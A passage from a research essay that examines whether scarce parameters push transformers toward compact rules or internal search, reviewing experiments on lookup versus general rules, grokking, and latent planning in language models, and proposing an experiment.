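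However, a transformer runs every layer on every token, so leaving a layer unused saves no computation. Search therefore adds no computation, but it competes with other uses of the layers. If no rule of thumb does well on some part of the data, a brief search could be the best use of a few layers. Readers of the essay suggested a mixture, in which learned rules of thumb narrow the options and a short search chooses among those left. This seems more plausible than a network that tries out thousands of options in a single pass.

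The essay also points out a gap in the compression argument, since a procedure can be short and general without being a search. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves any system of linear equations by a fixed sequence of operations and never compares candidate solutions, so it isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Even if a shortage of parameters did push a model towards compact procedures, some of them wouldn't be searches.

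### Simplicity in models with parameters to spare

Hubinger has also used double descent to argue that simplicity matters in very large models. In double descent, error on new data falls as models grow, rises near the size at which a model can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. This pattern appears mainly when training continues long after performance on held-out data has stopped improving.

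Beyond the peak, every model fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why a larger model does better. Hubinger concludes that the larger model must have found a better solution among the many that fit. If gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions, that solution is probably the simpler one. He thinks the larger model's description length might still be longer, but only because its weights contain a lot of noise. On this account, training can favour compact procedures even when parameters are plentiful, so a small parameter term would not rule out compression.

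Critics replied that the effect goes away if developers stop training when held-out performance stops improving, as they usually do. Another critic objected to the word "simple" because the solutions that gradient descent prefers may be smooth, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The case for search depends on solutions having short descriptions, which is a different property. Weight decay makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the parameters shortens the description without making the network smoother.

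Hubinger limited his claim to models with no training error, and said that larger models can be more complex before they reach zero training error. A language model that sees nearly all of its text once, and ends with a loss of around 2 nats, is far from fitting its training data perfectly, so his claim does not cover the runs Hoffmann's team used for their fit. It could apply to models that train many times on a small dataset, or to later training on a narrow set of examples.

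### Experiments that set lookup against a rule

Researchers can test some of this on artificial tasks where they know both the best lookup policy and the best general rule. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. It had to predict the target for each new input.

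The team drew a fixed number of tasks, M, and used only those in training, though with new inputs every time. Two strategies are possible:

- The lookup policy stores all M lists of weights. It compares them with the examples in the prompt and averages them, giving more weight to those that match better. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.
- The general rule is ridge regression, a formula that estimates the weights directly from the examples. It works equally well on tasks the model has never seen.

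When M, the number of training tasks, was 64 or less, the model matched the lookup policy and did badly on new tasks. As M grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. More training data made the model more like the lookup policy below a threshold number of tasks and more like ridge regression above it, even though the lookup policy would have had a lower training loss. For the main model, with 8 layers and vectors of length 128, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

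A model that stored its tasks imprecisely might also do fairly well on new ones. To check for this, the team compared the model with a lookup policy whose stored tasks they had blurred by the best possible amount. The model still did better on new tasks, so it had probably learned something other than an imprecise copy of its tasks.

This is good evidence that training can favour a general rule over stored cases, at least when a rule exists and the cases are numerous. The rule is a formula, like Gaussian elimination, and a network could compute it without a search. Some researchers have proposed that transformers solve such problems by running gradient descent internally, which would make them optimizers in Hubinger's sense. Raventós and colleagues think that claim needs more experiments.

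Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy would win. They used linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model had to infer the mix of balls in an urn from the balls drawn so far. They treated the trained model as a weighted average of the lookup policy and the general rule, with weights that depend on the following quantity:

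log odds of lookup = c × t^(1−a) × (loss advantage of lookup) − (complexity disadvantage of lookup)

Here t is the amount of training, and c and a are fitted constants. The exponent a describes how the loss falls with training, so it isn't the parameter exponent. The team estimated each strategy's complexity by running standard file-compression programs on its code and data. They raised each result to a fitted power, b, to allow for how hard the strategy is to build in a transformer.

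Early in training, lookup's complexity disadvantage outweighs its advantage, so the model follows the general rule. The advantage grows as training continues, and if M isn't too large the model eventually switches to lookup. With a = 0.5, doubling the complexity disadvantage would make the switch take four times as long.

With three fitted constants, the formula described the models' predictions very well, explaining an average of 97% of the variance in the regression task across 72 sets of conditions. The fit covers only the models' outputs on the tasks they trained on, so it doesn't show what the networks computed internally. The formula also allows only two strategies.

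The scarcity argument predicts the greatest pressure to compress in small models with long training, because the bits saved by an extra parameter grow with the number of training tokens per parameter. In Wurgaft's experiments, however, longer training moved models from the rule towards lookup, which makes this part of the argument look doubtful. The prediction and the finding can be reconciled, because the experiments kept the number of tasks fixed, while more text from the web also brings new cases. Still, the experiments show that more tokens per parameter doesn't always favour compression.

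### What changed with the size of the model

Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller model with 4 layers and vectors of length 64. It switched to the general rule at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, an eighth of the number for the main model. Assuming the standard transformer design, the main model has about 1.6 million parameters and the small one about 0.2 million, also a factor of eight. This looks like a direct effect of capacity, where a model stops using lookup once the list of tasks takes up a certain share of its parameters.

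The team's other results don't fit such a simple rule. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the main model wider had no effect. The researchers suggest that capacity matters only up to a point. Weight decay, a form of regularization that leaves the model's size unchanged, lowered the threshold in the main model, though the models that used it performed worse.

Wurgaft and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. When they widened the feedforward layers, where transformers are thought to store much of what they memorize, the models relied on lookup over a wider range of conditions. In their formula, the complexity penalty b fell exponentially with width.

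*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tried to separate capacity from the amount of data per task. A group of rare tasks shared a tenth of the training data, so each got less as their number grew. The model stopped retrieving stored tasks at about 5.0 rare tasks when its width was 32 and about 8.6 when its width was 512, so making it sixteen times wider raised the threshold by only 70%. When each rare task kept the same share of the data, the model still retrieved stored tasks at every number of rare tasks tested, up to eight. The paper concludes that the shrinking data per task drives the change, and capacity only shifts where it happens.

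Speed may matter more than capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible questions in division modulo a prime, which is arithmetic on a clock face with a prime number of hours. For a prime of 113, memorizing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the capacity the team had measured on random labels. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorization would require, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a list of answers.

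Models somewhat larger than that could have memorized the answers, but they still learned the general solution straight away. Only the larger models memorized the training questions first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. The team's explanation was that a model learns the general solution first when memorizing would take longer. They timed how long each model took to memorize random answers, and found that the time grew exponentially with the share of capacity the answers took up, from about 37 passes through the data at a tenth of capacity to about 3,100 at a half.

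Across ten primes, the size at which memorizing became as fast as generalizing correlated strongly with the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted. A model can therefore settle on a compact rule even when it could still store the cases, because being nearly short of space makes memorizing slow. This is a kind of capacity pressure, but it comes from the speed of gradient descent, and the fitted parameter term describes only the loss at the end of training.

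Some evidence suggests that a task's difficulty relative to capacity also affects which of two rules a model learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers. Some learned a one-stage method, and others a two-stage method that also worked on lists longer than any in training. With 64 possible numbers, nearly all the models learned the one-stage method, and with 512, most learned the two-stage one. The paper's explanation is that the network uses its second layer when the task is hard for the capacity available. But a small difference between the starting weights of the two layers was enough to push all 100 runs to one method or the other.

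General mechanisms need not compete with memorization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorize sequences faster, partly because they get better at memorizing in general. In one-layer transformers, the feedforward layer stored particular sequences, while the attention layer, which lets the model use earlier tokens, learned reusable representations that made new sequences easier to store and recall. If larger networks work the same way, a compact general mechanism found in one could be only an efficient way to memorize.

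### Planning in larger language models

In these artificial tasks, smaller models tended to prefer the general rule, but the evidence from real language models links planning to larger size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning inside five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" and not "a", the model must have selected "accountant" before writing the article.

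The small and large Qwen-3 models trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them comes close to changing N at fixed data. The table adds the parameter terms from Besiroglu's refit. All five sizes are within the range of model sizes in that fit, although that fit used models trained on different text.

| Parameters | Parameter term (nats) | Choice of article when "an" is right |
|---|---|---|
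| 0.6 billion | 0.43 | always "a" |
| 1.7 billion | 0.30 | always "a" |
| 4 billion | 0.22 | sometimes "an" |
| 8 billion | 0.17 | "an" more often |
| 14 billion | 0.14 | "an" over 80% of the time |

The model with the smallest parameter term planned best. Hanna and Ameisen checked that the planning was real by changing the models' internal activity. When they switched off the features that represented the planned word, the models were less likely to choose "an". When they made those features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, the model became more likely to choose it.

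The larger models often picked the rhyme for a couplet in advance. Steering them towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme mostly didn't prepare for it, so the models weren't working backwards from the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes a lot of a network's resources, and that models learn it only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their loss. A model short of parameters would then learn planning later. They also note that next-token training always supplies the correct previous word, so a model's bad planning doesn't affect the text it continues from. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where the model has to continue from its own output.

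Planning one word ahead is much less than a mesa-optimizer does, and nothing in these tests shows a model generating several options and scoring them against an objective. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about the trend with size. In three families of models, it found that larger models had clearer internal traces of a planned word. But only particular models had places in the network where changing those traces changed the output, and clear traces did not guarantee them.

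### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have varied N at fixed data, fitted the parameter term and identified the algorithm inside each model, all in one experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the width of their models and compared outputs, but did not fit loss against parameter count. Barkeshli's team fitted the term on tasks that amount to learning a table, but did not examine the networks' internal algorithms. Hanna and Ameisen looked inside their models, but they studied ordinary language, where the best lookup policy is unknown.

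Such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Generate text that mixes random facts with no rule behind them, problems with a short formula, and mazes that a search can solve compactly. Include many kinds of problem at different frequencies, because a single rule would make the loss drop suddenly instead of following a power law.
2. Train about ten sizes of model on each of several amounts of text, with the training settings tuned for each size and no weight decay. The ratio of tokens to parameters should vary enough to separate the two terms.
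3. Fit a floor plus A/N^α at each amount of text, and calculate how much loss one more parameter would save.
4. Test every model on unseen problems, then disable parts of the network to find out whether its answers depend on stored cases, a formula or a comparison of candidates.
5. Repeat the runs with weight decay, and with more kinds of problem in the same amount of text.

If a scarcity of parameters drives compression, formulas and searches should be most common in the models where an extra parameter reduces the loss most, and lookup should replace them as N grows. If the variety of the data drives it instead, formulas and searches should depend on the number of kinds of problem and hardly at all on N. If search needs as much capacity as Hanna and Ameisen suspect planning does, the maze searches should appear only in the larger models, after the formulas. The maze results would be the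 hardest to interpret, because a network might solve mazes with a compact rule that never compares routes, and the tests in step 4 would have to detect such a rule.
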